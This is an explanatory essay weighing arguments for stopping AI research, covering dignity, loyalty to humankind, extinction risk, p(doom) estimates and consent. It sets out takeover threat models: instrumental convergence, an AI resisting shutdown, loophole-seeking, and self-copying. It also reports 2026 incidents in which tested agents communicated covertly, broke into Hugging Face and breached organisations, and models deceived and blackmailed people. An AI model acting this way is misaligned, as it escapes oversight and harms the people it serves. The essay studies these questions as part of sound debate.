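Leo made AI the subject of his first encyclical, the most authoritative kind of letter a pope usually writes. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's letter on the rights of workers, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Associated Press' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* reports that the encyclical calls for strong regulation and a slowdown of AI. It also reports that Leo told journalists in late September that he was not in "panic mode" but that experts' warnings deserved to be taken seriously.

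A few days earlier, in *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, Leo XIV (2026) had been more hopeful, saying that AI might improve medicine, food supplies and our understanding of the universe. He also warned of surveillance, manipulation and autonomous weapons, and said that as our power grows we must become better at discerning what serves "God-given human dignity".

Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that Leo told the October meeting that the most urgent need was for international institutions that could apply ethical principles people already know. He did not call for a stop to AI research, although one of the meeting's sponsors was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. He encouraged governments to work towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and said that people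 must reject particular applications of AI when necessary and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always stay under human control.

The word "always" makes his rule about such decisions unconditional, so a machine that judged prisoners more fairly than any human would still need human oversight. His remarks about powerful AI depend more on its likely effects. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes an English version in which he preferred a reliable system to a very powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". This particular objection would disappear if someone could adequately foresee and control those consequences. The Vatican therefore asks for limits on AI, some of them absolute, and for slower development, but it doesn't ask anyone to stop the research.

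People who want dignity to support a complete stop may find more help in Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), an essay against human cloning, Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument, but he thought that in crucial cases it expresses wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He asked whether anyone could give a fully adequate argument for the horror of incest between father and daughter, even when both consent. Few people can, and few would conclude that their horror is a mistake. Kass held that when revulsion is that widespread, the people who want to go ahead have to justify themselves. The same reasoning could put the burden of proof on AI companies if enough people felt revulsion at artificial minds.

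But revulsion has a poor record. Many Americans were once revolted by marriages between black and white people, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust has long helped majorities to degrade minorities. Kass knew that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. To tell wisdom from prejudice, he needs a reason independent of the revulsion, and human dignity is supposed to help supply one.

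The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in a 2003 editorial, "Dignity is a useless concept", that appeals to dignity in medicine either restate the demand to respect persons and their autonomy or are mere slogans. For example, when doctors speak of a patient's right to die with dignity, they usually mean that the patient may refuse treatment. Some ethicists say that students violate the dignity of the dead when they practise procedures on fresh corpses. Macklin replied that the wishes of the living are what matter in such cases.

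In "The Stupidity of Dignity" (2008), the psychologist Steven Pinker attacked a collection of essays from the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass had earlier led. He argued that ideas of what is dignified change with time and place, that people readily give up dignity for something they value more, as when they undergo a colonoscopy to avoid cancer, and that rulers have often used dignity as an excuse for repression. If he is right, dignity cannot be the worth that nobody may trade, because people routinely trade it for medical care.

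The collection that Pinker attacked contains a good reply. In it, Daniel Sulmasy, a physician and philosopher, distinguishes attributed dignity from intrinsic dignity. Other people confer attributed dignity through respect and good manners, and a patient in a hospital gown may lose some of it. Human beings have intrinsic dignity because of the kind of being they are, so an embarrassing examination does not reduce it. Pinker's examples mostly concern attributed dignity. Macklin's charge is harder to answer, since "respect for persons" may express much the same idea as intrinsic dignity. If so, the word "dignity" is redundant, but the idea still has content. Most people think that a nurse wrongs a patient with severe dementia by mocking him, even if he has little autonomy left and will never notice.

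Sulmasy's distinction defends dignity against Pinker's criticism but makes it less useful as an argument against superintelligence. Intrinsic dignity does not depend on intelligence, so an infant has as much of it as a physicist. *Antiqua et nova* likewise grounds a person's worth in being made in God's image rather than in skills or achievements. A superintelligence or its owners could treat people with contempt, but its mere existence would not take intrinsic dignity from anyone, because that dignity does not depend on humans being the most intelligent things on Earth.

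Defenders of a stop could answer that people will feel worthless next to such machines and will treat one another that way. That may well happen, but it is a forecast about human behaviour and might turn out false, as it largely did for chess players, who kept playing after computers beat the world champion. On the strongest reading, then, dignity supports firm limits on what anyone may do to people with AI much more than it supports a ban on building it.

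### Loyalty to humankind

One can accept Samuel Butler's appeal to side with one's own species without believing that machines are wicked or that human beings are sacred. On this view, we owe humankind something like what we owe our families. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, and she need not show that her child is cleverer or capable of greater happiness. If we may be loyal to humankind in this way, we may also refuse to hand the world to successors who would enjoy it more. This becomes a case for stopping AI research if we add the claim that the research will lead to such a handover.

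The obvious objection is that this is *speciesism*, a term that the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 and the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). A speciesist gives less weight to a being's interests merely because it belongs to another species. Singer compares this to racism, since species, like race, is a biological category that doesn't determine how much a being can suffer. Metzinger and Beckers both quote his principle that equal suffering counts equally, whatever the nature of the being that suffers. Schwitzgebel calls it bigotry to put human welfare too far ahead of AI persons' welfare. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has made a similar charge against people who would delay AI for the sake of humanity.

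The English philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge of speciesism in a lecture called "The Human Prejudice", published after his death in a 2006 collection. He agreed that human beings have no special importance from the point of view of the universe, but he thought the universe has no point of view, so they can't be unimportant from it either. He argued that we have to judge importance from some point of view, and that ours is a human one. For Williams, "it's a human being" can be a good reason to help someone, and we don't need to check first whether the person is self-aware or can make plans.

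He also denied that this reason works the way race does for a racist. Racists who are asked to justify themselves usually claim that the other group is stupid or dishonest, which suggests that even they don't think race alone is enough. People who rescue a stranger because she is human seldom feel they need a further reason.

Williams then imagined that benevolent, fair-minded aliens, much wiser than we are, arrive on Earth. They study us carefully and conclude that the world would go better without us. Some humans are persuaded and help them. Williams thought the right question to ask those humans would be "Which side are you on?" His aliens closely resemble the superintelligence that some people would welcome as our successor, though he was not writing about AI.

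Singer has replied that people also ask this question in wars and racial conflicts, often to silence anyone who doubts that their side is right. A white South African under apartheid could have put the question to a white critic of the regime. The objection is serious because we cannot tell from loyalty alone when our own side is behaving badly. Williams might answer that every form of loyalty has limits. The mother may save her own child first, but she may not steal a stranger's kidney to do so. Someone loyal to humankind could still think it wrong to torture a conscious machine.

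Loyalty to humankind is easier to defend as a reason not to create successors than as a reason to mistreat beings who already exist. Singer's best examples are animals on farms and in laboratories, which suffer because people discount their interests. If nobody builds the successors, they never exist and so can't be deprived of anything. The charge of speciesism then has to rest on the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of beings who are never created.

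Loyalty also gives a reason to object in some cases where the argument from extinction may not. Suppose that everyone now alive has a long and happy life, but people gradually stop having children and machines with even better lives replace them. Nobody dies early, so someone with a person-affecting view may see little to regret. Someone with an impersonal view might even welcome the change. A person loyal to humankind would still object to ending the human line, however good the machines' lives were.

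But the same loyalty permits AI that serves people, and may even favour it, as with a machine that could cure cancer and would never displace us. It gives no reason to forbid a superintelligence that everyone knows will leave human beings alive and in charge. Although the premise itself does not depend on a forecast, anyone who uses it to justify stopping research has to show that the research is likely to end in our replacement.

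### What each axiom has to assume

Some of these objections require us to assume more about AI than others do. The table compares their assumptions about AI and ethics. The last column covers the earlier case of a superintelligence that nobody doubts is safe.

| Objection | What must be true about AI | What must be true about ethics | Does it forbid a superintelligence proven safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
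| AI might suffer (Metzinger, Beckers) | Machines may be able to suffer | Preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness | Only while it might suffer |
| A safe AI person is a slave (Schwitzgebel) | A safe machine may have humanlike moral standing | Designing a person without self-respect is wrong even if she is happy | Yes, unless people know it is not a person |
| Strong AI is an abomination (Hoel) | Machines can have general intelligence | Making such a machine is wrong even if it wrongs nobody | Yes |
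| AI violates human dignity | Building AI degrades people, whatever the rules on its use | Every human being has a worth that nobody may trade | Probably not |
| AI betrays humankind | The research is likely to end in our replacement | We may side with our own species, even against better successors | No |

Hoel needs to assume the least about AI, since general-purpose systems already exist in some form, but his moral premise is the hardest to defend to someone who doesn't already share it. The premises about dignity and loyalty appeal to many more people, but anyone who uses them to demand a stop must also predict what AI will do to people, and that prediction could be wrong.

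The objections also conflict with one another. Someone loyal to humankind will want any advanced AI to put human interests first, but if that AI is a person, Schwitzgebel thinks building it would be an atrocity. Leo XIV avoids the conflict by denying that machines can be persons, but on his view every argument about artificial suffering and slavery also lacks a victim. Opponents of AI could hold both loyalty and Schwitzgebel's axiom if they wanted no AI persons, servile or free. They would then have little reason to oppose a powerful machine that had no inner life and did what people asked.

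## The case that the danger alone is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence because they expect it to kill everyone. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was studying how to control advanced AI before most of today's AI companies existed. The central claim of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quoted in full by Ethics Unwrapped, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die". This doesn't imply that artificial minds are wrong in themselves. In the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares said that AI "done right" could help humanity with other dangers, but that we are nowhere near doing it right.

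### From training to extinction

The argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers write a conventional program line by line and can usually find out why it did something. To make a modern model, they write a procedure that repeatedly makes small adjustments to about a trillion numbers to improve the model at its task. Soares said on the podcast The Great Simplification that after a year of this the computer talks and "no one really knows why". He compares the process to breeding animals, since a breeder can select for behaviour without understanding the DNA that produces it.

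A process like this can produce goals that nobody chose. Soares gives the example of a chatbot that says it should never encourage a teenager to commit suicide, then encourages one to do it after a long conversation. Written rules may not help much. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio considers an AI with a goal and a rule about what it must not do to reach it. If the AI can't easily reach the goal within the rule, it may look for an action that fits the rule's wording but defeats its purpose, as a company's lawyers might. An AI cleverer than the people who drafted the rule would probably find loopholes they had missed.

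These goals needn't include harming anyone. Soares argues that an AI can achieve almost any goal better with more resources, so a powerful AI would compete with us for them. Builders of a skyscraper kill the ants on the site without hating them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the general idea, which philosophers call *instrumental convergence*. Whatever its final goal, an AI has reason to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its goals from changing. Even an AI that only wanted to calculate more digits of pi would have a reason to stop people from turning it off.

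Soares thinks humanity could work out how to control AI if it had several tries. When a method of control fails on a weak AI, the AI can't get away and its makers learn from the failure. If the method fails on an AI that can copy itself across the internet and take control of the world's resources, nobody gets a second try. He compares predicting how to fight such a system to predicting in 1800 how to fight a modern army.

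Extinction may not require any AI to rebel. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Henri Mattila interviewed David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who now runs the campaign group Evitable. Krueger expects firms that let AI make their decisions to outcompete firms that keep people in charge. Once robots could mine, manufacture and build more robots, the economy would no longer need people, and it might turn the Earth's resources into more robots. He admits he can't say exactly how extinction would happen, but he considers it "more likely than not" on the present course.

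If a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, no country can protect itself just by not building one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty that binds governments as well as companies. Soares would let people keep today's chatbots, self-driving cars and narrow medical AI. He wants governments to monitor one another and, if a country breaks the treaty, to try sabotage before force. Krueger would get rid of the giant data centres, the recent AI chips and the advanced means of making those chips. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, wants a permanent ban. In a milder essay, Bengio asks for slower development, treaties and heavy investment in safety research, even if a cure for cancer comes a little later.

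A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book objects that it leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Moderate disagreements about these questions produce very different forecasts. If one person gives the pessimistic answer to each question an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier answers were also pessimistic, and another gives each 50 per cent, the first puts the chance of all three at about 51 per cent and the second at 12.5 per cent.

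0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.13

Only the first person thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. But 13 per cent is still a very high chance of losing everything, and Soares thinks the second person should want a stop too.

### The aeroplane without landing gear

Soares asks us to imagine engineers warning passengers that an aeroplane has no landing gear and will crash. The engineers who built it agree that the landing gear is missing, but they plan to make some during the flight and think they have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. Few people would board. He makes the same point with a bridge that has a 25 per cent chance of collapsing. A city would close it and build a better one, whatever the benefits of keeping it open.

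The comparison works best against people who already accept that the risk is large, because even the optimists' estimate is high enough that passengers would refuse to board. Some of these people build AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

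Soares says such people seldom claim humanity ought to take the gamble; they think they can't prevent it and are trying to improve the odds. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This gives Soares some support, though wanting to slow down is different from wanting to stop.

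Someone who puts the risk at one in a million can reject the comparison, because they think the aeroplane is safe to board. The comparison also assumes that staying on the ground does little harm. People on a burning island might well accept an 80 per cent chance of landing safely, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that people who will otherwise die of old age may have reason to accept a considerable risk from AI. But the comparison also understates the problem in one respect, since a cautious passenger can refuse to board and nobody can opt out of a superintelligence.

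### Why leave out the axiom

Yudkowsky and Soares could add Hoel's axiom to their argument, but it is much more controversial than their own moral premise. Almost every moral view, whether person-affecting or impersonal, condemns the death of everyone. Soares has met people who say that perhaps humanity should die, but they never say this about their little sister. Far fewer people already believe that it is wrong to make a thinking machine. Agreeing that extinction would be terrible gives both sides a shared premise, though it doesn't settle how much risk of extinction to accept.

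The risk argument also does not depend on the question of consciousness, which caused Hoel so much trouble. Bengio points out that an AI's danger depends on what it can do and what it is trying to do. A machine that could design a lethal virus and had a reason to release it would be just as dangerous if it felt nothing, so regulators could act without a theory of consciousness.

A demand based on danger can also change with the evidence. Hoel treated this as a weakness, because the demand no longer holds if the danger goes away. But if a superintelligence were proven safe, it is hard to see why someone who wanted to prevent deaths should still forbid a machine that could cure cancer.

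Some critics doubt that the argument can be tested against evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers almost no empirical support. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

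Soares's critics have a point about how he treats tests. He counts misbehaviour by today's chatbots as evidence for his view, but good behaviour by a weak AI doesn't reassure him, because the decisive test comes when an AI is strong enough to win. This may be fair, since engineers learn much more about a bridge when a small model of it collapses than when the model stands. But it means that well-behaved chatbots won't change his mind. A better understanding of AI might, for instance if engineers could read a model's goals directly and correctly predict what it would do in new situations.

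Governments also restrict dangerous technology without first agreeing that it is wrong in itself. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a ban to existing controls on chemical weapons and nuclear technology. They argue that a ban needn't intrude much on ordinary life today, because the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but that a laptop might be enough if research continues for ten years.

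Mattila supports nuclear controls but replies that "more intelligent software" doesn't obviously threaten our existence. He is right that the precedents are limited, since they show that danger can justify a ban but not that AI is dangerous enough to justify one. Everyone could see what a nuclear bomb did to a city, whereas the case that superintelligence is dangerous still rests mostly on argument.

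### How likely people think it is

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his personal view, not the company's. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives Yudkowsky's figure as roughly 95 to 100 per cent.

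People often call such a figure "p(doom)", but they don't all mean the same thing by doom. Amodei's 25 per cent, for instance, is the chance that things go "really, really badly". The *List of p(doom) values* kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, warns that many people also don't specify a time span.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of published AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. To test whether the wording changed the answers, it randomly assigned each researcher one of three versions of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years. The median estimate for each version was either 5 or 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

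The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer figures for a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly until 2030, the median expert puts the chance of this at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08, 1 and 2 per cent. Sudden extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so the experts' estimates for it should be no higher. The experts answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before the most serious incidents of the summer.

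Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, because humanity has no records of earlier encounters with superintelligence. Cosmos Institute contrasts them with the work of John Graunt, who in 1662 used London's parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before they were six, a sum anyone could repeat.

CSET's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends replacing the single probability with two numbers. *Belief* measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and *plausibility* measures how far the evidence fails to rule it out. Suppose that, by weight, 5 per cent of the evidence points towards extinction, 60 per cent points against it and 35 per cent points neither way:

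belief = 0.05

plausibility = 1 − 0.60 = 0.40

This may explain some of the disagreement about stopping. People who want a stop tend to look at plausibility, because they don't want anyone to build a machine that might well kill us all. Sceptics want belief to be higher before they give up the benefits.

### What the agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July,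 but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

These incidents support the early steps of the extinction argument. The agents had a narrow task and pursued it in ways nobody had asked for, and their makers were slow to notice. In some earlier experiments, models deceived and blackmailed people. Financial Express says those were controlled tests and don't show that AI can escape into the real world, but that doesn't apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, a real company.

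But wanting to understand a test is very different from wanting the world's resources, and Hubinger says the risk from current models is low. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, is more worried about the near future. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano said most people "could die" if that happened, but this is still a less dire prediction than Soares's.

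An AI would also have to do a great deal of physical work to kill eight billion people. According to Scripps News, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a clever enough AI might trick a human into making and releasing a deadly virus, and Soares suggests it could use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such an attempt would more likely fail. He compares it to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece can ruin the model. An AI might still succeed, but the July incidents provide no evidence that it could. They should make us noticeably more worried that developers will lose control of capable agents, and somewhat more worried about extinction.

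### Distraction, frailty and checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues examine three popular arguments against worrying about extinction and find all of them unconvincing. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the paper sets out each argument's premises clearly enough for readers to judge for themselves.

The *distraction argument* is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. Critics say it also attracts investment to AI and lets executives dominate the policy debate. Swoboda and colleagues answer that ChatGPT's success explains the investment better, and that people can attend to more than one danger. In 2024, for instance, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. They concede that there may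 be some trade-off, since cleaning biased training data may do little to prevent extinction. Still, Sanders's data-centre bill, which covers jobs and electricity prices as well as extinction, suggests that politicians can take up both kinds of harm. If the distraction were real, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction, but it would not show that extinction is unlikely.

According to the *argument from human frailty*, AI threatens our existence only when people are careless, ignorant or malicious. On this view, we already have good reasons to reduce these failings, so we needn't devote much effort to scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several groups of researchers might each act responsibly and still create a danger when someone combines their results. A defender could call the combination careless too, but if every failure counts as frailty, the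 argument no longer helps us decide what to do. To learn which failings matter most, we would have to study the same scenarios we were supposed to neglect. Advocates of a stop can also use human frailty to support their case. If a company that worries about safety misconfigures its tests, that is a reason not to build a machine when the first mistake with it would cause extinction.

According to the *checkpoints argument*, people will have many chances to intervene. A superintelligence would need us to supply electricity and chips until machines could run the whole economy, and we could refuse it weapons or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues think we would act too late, because a superintelligence could copy itself, make money on financial markets and hack its way to whatever we had refused it. This reply depends heavily on defining superintelligence as far better than us at nearly everything,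 and it doesn't show that a real system would reach that level before anyone noticed and reacted. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack within days, and although OpenAI took longer to trace it, the response was soon enough given what the agents in that attack could do.

The most promising checkpoint comes before anyone builds a superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent doomsday computer is "straightforward: don't build one". He meant this as reassurance, but it is also what Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for. But people would have to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. New models often have abilities that their makers didn't predict, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Amodei's decision in 2026 to delay Anthropic's next training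 run is far from a treaty, but it suggests that companies may hold back more readily once they have seen something go wrong.

### Waiting for proof

A demand to stop AI research is easy to delay if it rests on a disputed probability. AI companies can always ask for more research before anyone restricts them and find some experts who agree, because estimates of the danger range from a few per cent to near certainty. Mattila defends the principle behind such requests, which is that the people who want to intervene must make the case when basic freedoms are at stake.

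Soares and Bengio put the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger. Passengers don't have to prove that an aeroplane will crash before they refuse to board, and Bengio says that with stakes this high we should want very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. In Soares's favourite precedent, governments agreed in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, before scientists had finished confirming that they had caused the hole over Antarctica.

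This reply can't apply to every imagined danger, or nobody could build anything. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying it, and the laboratory went ahead. AI companies have no comparable evidence of safety, and some of their own safety researchers say that the danger is real. It therefore seems fair to put the burden of proof on the companies rather than on their critics.

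But this requires a moral premise about who has to prove what, which no forecast can supply. The premise is much weaker than Hoel's axiom, since a company could satisfy it by showing that its machine was safe. Most people already accept something like it for aeroplanes and medicines. An advocate could rely on expected value instead, but would then have to defend a particular number. People who reject the premise can keep waiting for proof of danger, but if Soares is right that we get only one try, that proof may come too late to act on.

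## The case from rights and consent

Suppose the AI companies are right that the danger is small, the benefits are enormous, and the expected value favours going ahead. Someone could still object that the companies are gambling with other people's lives without their consent. Medicine already requires such consent. In 1908 surgeons in New York removed a tumour from Mary Schloendorff, who said she had agreed only to an examination. She lost her lawsuit because the court would not hold a charitable hospital responsible for its doctors. But Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in the 1914 ruling that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, and it is no defence that the patient needed the operation.

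Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. Companies that develop ever more powerful AI expose everyone alive to a serious risk of death.
2. Nobody may expose another person to a serious risk of death without that person's consent, even if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.
3. Most people have not consented.
4. Therefore the companies must stop until people consent or the risk is no longer serious.

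Premise 1 is a forecast, while premise 2 is a moral axiom because no forecast could overturn it. If superintelligence were proved safe, the axiom would still hold, but it would no longer rule out building it. The argument also differs from Yudkowsky and Soares's. If everyone freely agreed to a 20 per cent chance of extinction, the consent argument would allow the work to continue, but Soares would presumably still call it madness.

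### Who makes the argument

Many people who warn about AI borrow the language of rights and consent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that AI companies are playing Russian roulette with every human being "without our permission" (TeamDay, *Stuart Russell*). In February 2026 he called on governments to stop the companies (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). But the remedy he hopes for is AI with mathematical proofs of safety, so safety would probably satisfy him even without anyone's permission. Jacob Coxon also writes of gambling in the resignation post that Fortune (2026) quotes, but he leaves open whether the gamble is wrong because the risk is too high or because nobody was asked.

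Campaign groups mostly argue from the danger itself. ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* stresses that experts who speak of extinction mean the death of everyone on Earth. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI describes its work as pushing "the catastrophic risk frame". *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) asks whether anyone should build general AI at all, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to create more general intelligence, because such intelligence may be bad for a species in the long run.

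Only a few people seem to make the consent argument explicitly, most clearly the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, including the passenger's two closest relatives. A sane passenger would decline. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

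He has a precedent for this. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely and went ahead without asking the rest of the world. The report on the question, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable".

Yet even Häggström, the argument's clearest advocate, accepts only a weaker version of premise 2. He concludes that individual consent, as doctors understand it, doesn't suit projects that affect whole societies, and he asks for democratic consent instead.

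Lawyers can argue from rights without mentioning consent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a duty to regulate AI because of the human right to life, which it treats as the source of other rights. But the paper also notes that AI may help contain disease outbreaks, so the same right can favour using it. The right to life therefore supports regulation more clearly than a complete stop.

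### Whether a risk can wrong someone who comes to no harm

Most people think a man wrongs a sleeping stranger if he loads one bullet into a gun with a hundred chambers, spins it, points it at her and pulls the trigger, even if the gun doesn't fire and she comes to no harm and never finds out. They would probably think so even if he stood to win a fortune and meant to give her half. If they are correct, people have a right not to be put at serious risk as well as a right not to be killed.

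One explanation, from contractualism, is that the man could not justify to the stranger a principle that lets people do this. But contractualists disagree about how to judge such principles when nobody knows who will suffer. *Ex ante* contractualists judge them by each person's prospects beforehand, while *ex post* contractualists judge them by how people actually fare.

In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view. He discusses a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leave them unharmed. Beforehand, every child has better prospects with the riskier vaccine, so Frick thinks we may use it. But about a thousand children will then die, and on the ex post view each of them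 has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have.

This dispute matters less for extinction, because a risk of extinction would end with either everyone dying or no one dying. If eight billion people each faced a separate 1 per cent risk of death, some of them would almost certainly die. If they all shared a single 1 per cent risk of extinction, there would be a 99 per cent chance that nobody died of it.

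chance that somebody dies, separate risks = 1 − 0.99^8,000,000,000 ≈ 1

chance that somebody dies, extinction = 0.01

Some ex post contractualists weight a complaint by the chance that somebody will end up with it. For extinction, that chance is 1 per cent, the same as each person's risk beforehand, so these contractualists and ex ante contractualists start from the same number.

Neither kind adds up different people's complaints. This protects the villager from millions of buyers who want cheaper shoes, but it also means that eight billion deaths give no individual a stronger complaint than one death would. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies this to charity. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. A donor who helps to prevent extinction may lower each person's risk of death by a minute amount, whereas a net can protect a particular child from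 a much larger risk. A contractualist might therefore prefer the nets. This does little to defend AI companies, because stopping them would remove all the risk they create, and putting someone's life at risk usually needs more justification than failing to save it.

### Extinction without counting future lives

On a contractualist view, extinction can be terribly wrong even if the lives it prevents count for nothing. In "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued that people who never exist have no complaint. She located the wrong in the harm to people who do exist, who may die early and in pain or despair at being the last generation. In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Frick agreed that possible people have no claim to be born, but he thinks we have a reason to preserve humanity because it is valuable in itself. However, we don't owe this preservation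 to anyone in particular, so Frick's reason can't support a person's complaint that nobody asked for their consent.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that possible people may have claims. They follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that existence can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. A possible person might then have a claim to exist, though not necessarily the same kind of claim that a living person has to a benefit.

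Even if advocates of consent are right, they gain little by relying on future people, who can't agree to the gamble or to a stop. Häggström finds much to like in longtermism but has come to regard it as "an impractical detour" in this debate. He would rather talk about the people AI may kill by 2030.

### What a 1 per cent risk amounts to

If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, then:

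expected deaths = 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

risk to each person = 0.01 = 1 in 100

The consent argument depends only on the 1 in 100 chance, not on the 80 million deaths that would matter to someone who adds up outcomes.

Regulators already limit risks of this kind. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) oversees dangerous workplaces, including chemical plants. Its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes a criterion under which all individuals have "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection". A risk above the limit is unacceptable "whatever the benefits". HSE sets the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society. How far a 1 per cent risk of extinction exceeds this limit depends on how long people are exposed to it.

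| Period over which people run the 1 per cent risk | Risk to each person per year | Compared with HSE's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 100 | 100 times as high |
| 10 years | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times as high |
| 100 years | 1 in 10,000 | Equal |

HSE is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It proposes that an accident at a major industrial site which kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator wrote for its chemical-plant inspectors and has since withdrawn, assumes that the tolerable chance falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. For eight billion deaths, that would give:

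1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 800 billion per year

HSE did not design the rule for extinction risks, and says the rule applies directly only to major industrial installations. It also describes its limits as guidelines and allows departures from them for exceptional reasons. The comparison still shows how much more risk AI companies may be imposing than a chemical company would normally be allowed to impose on its neighbours.

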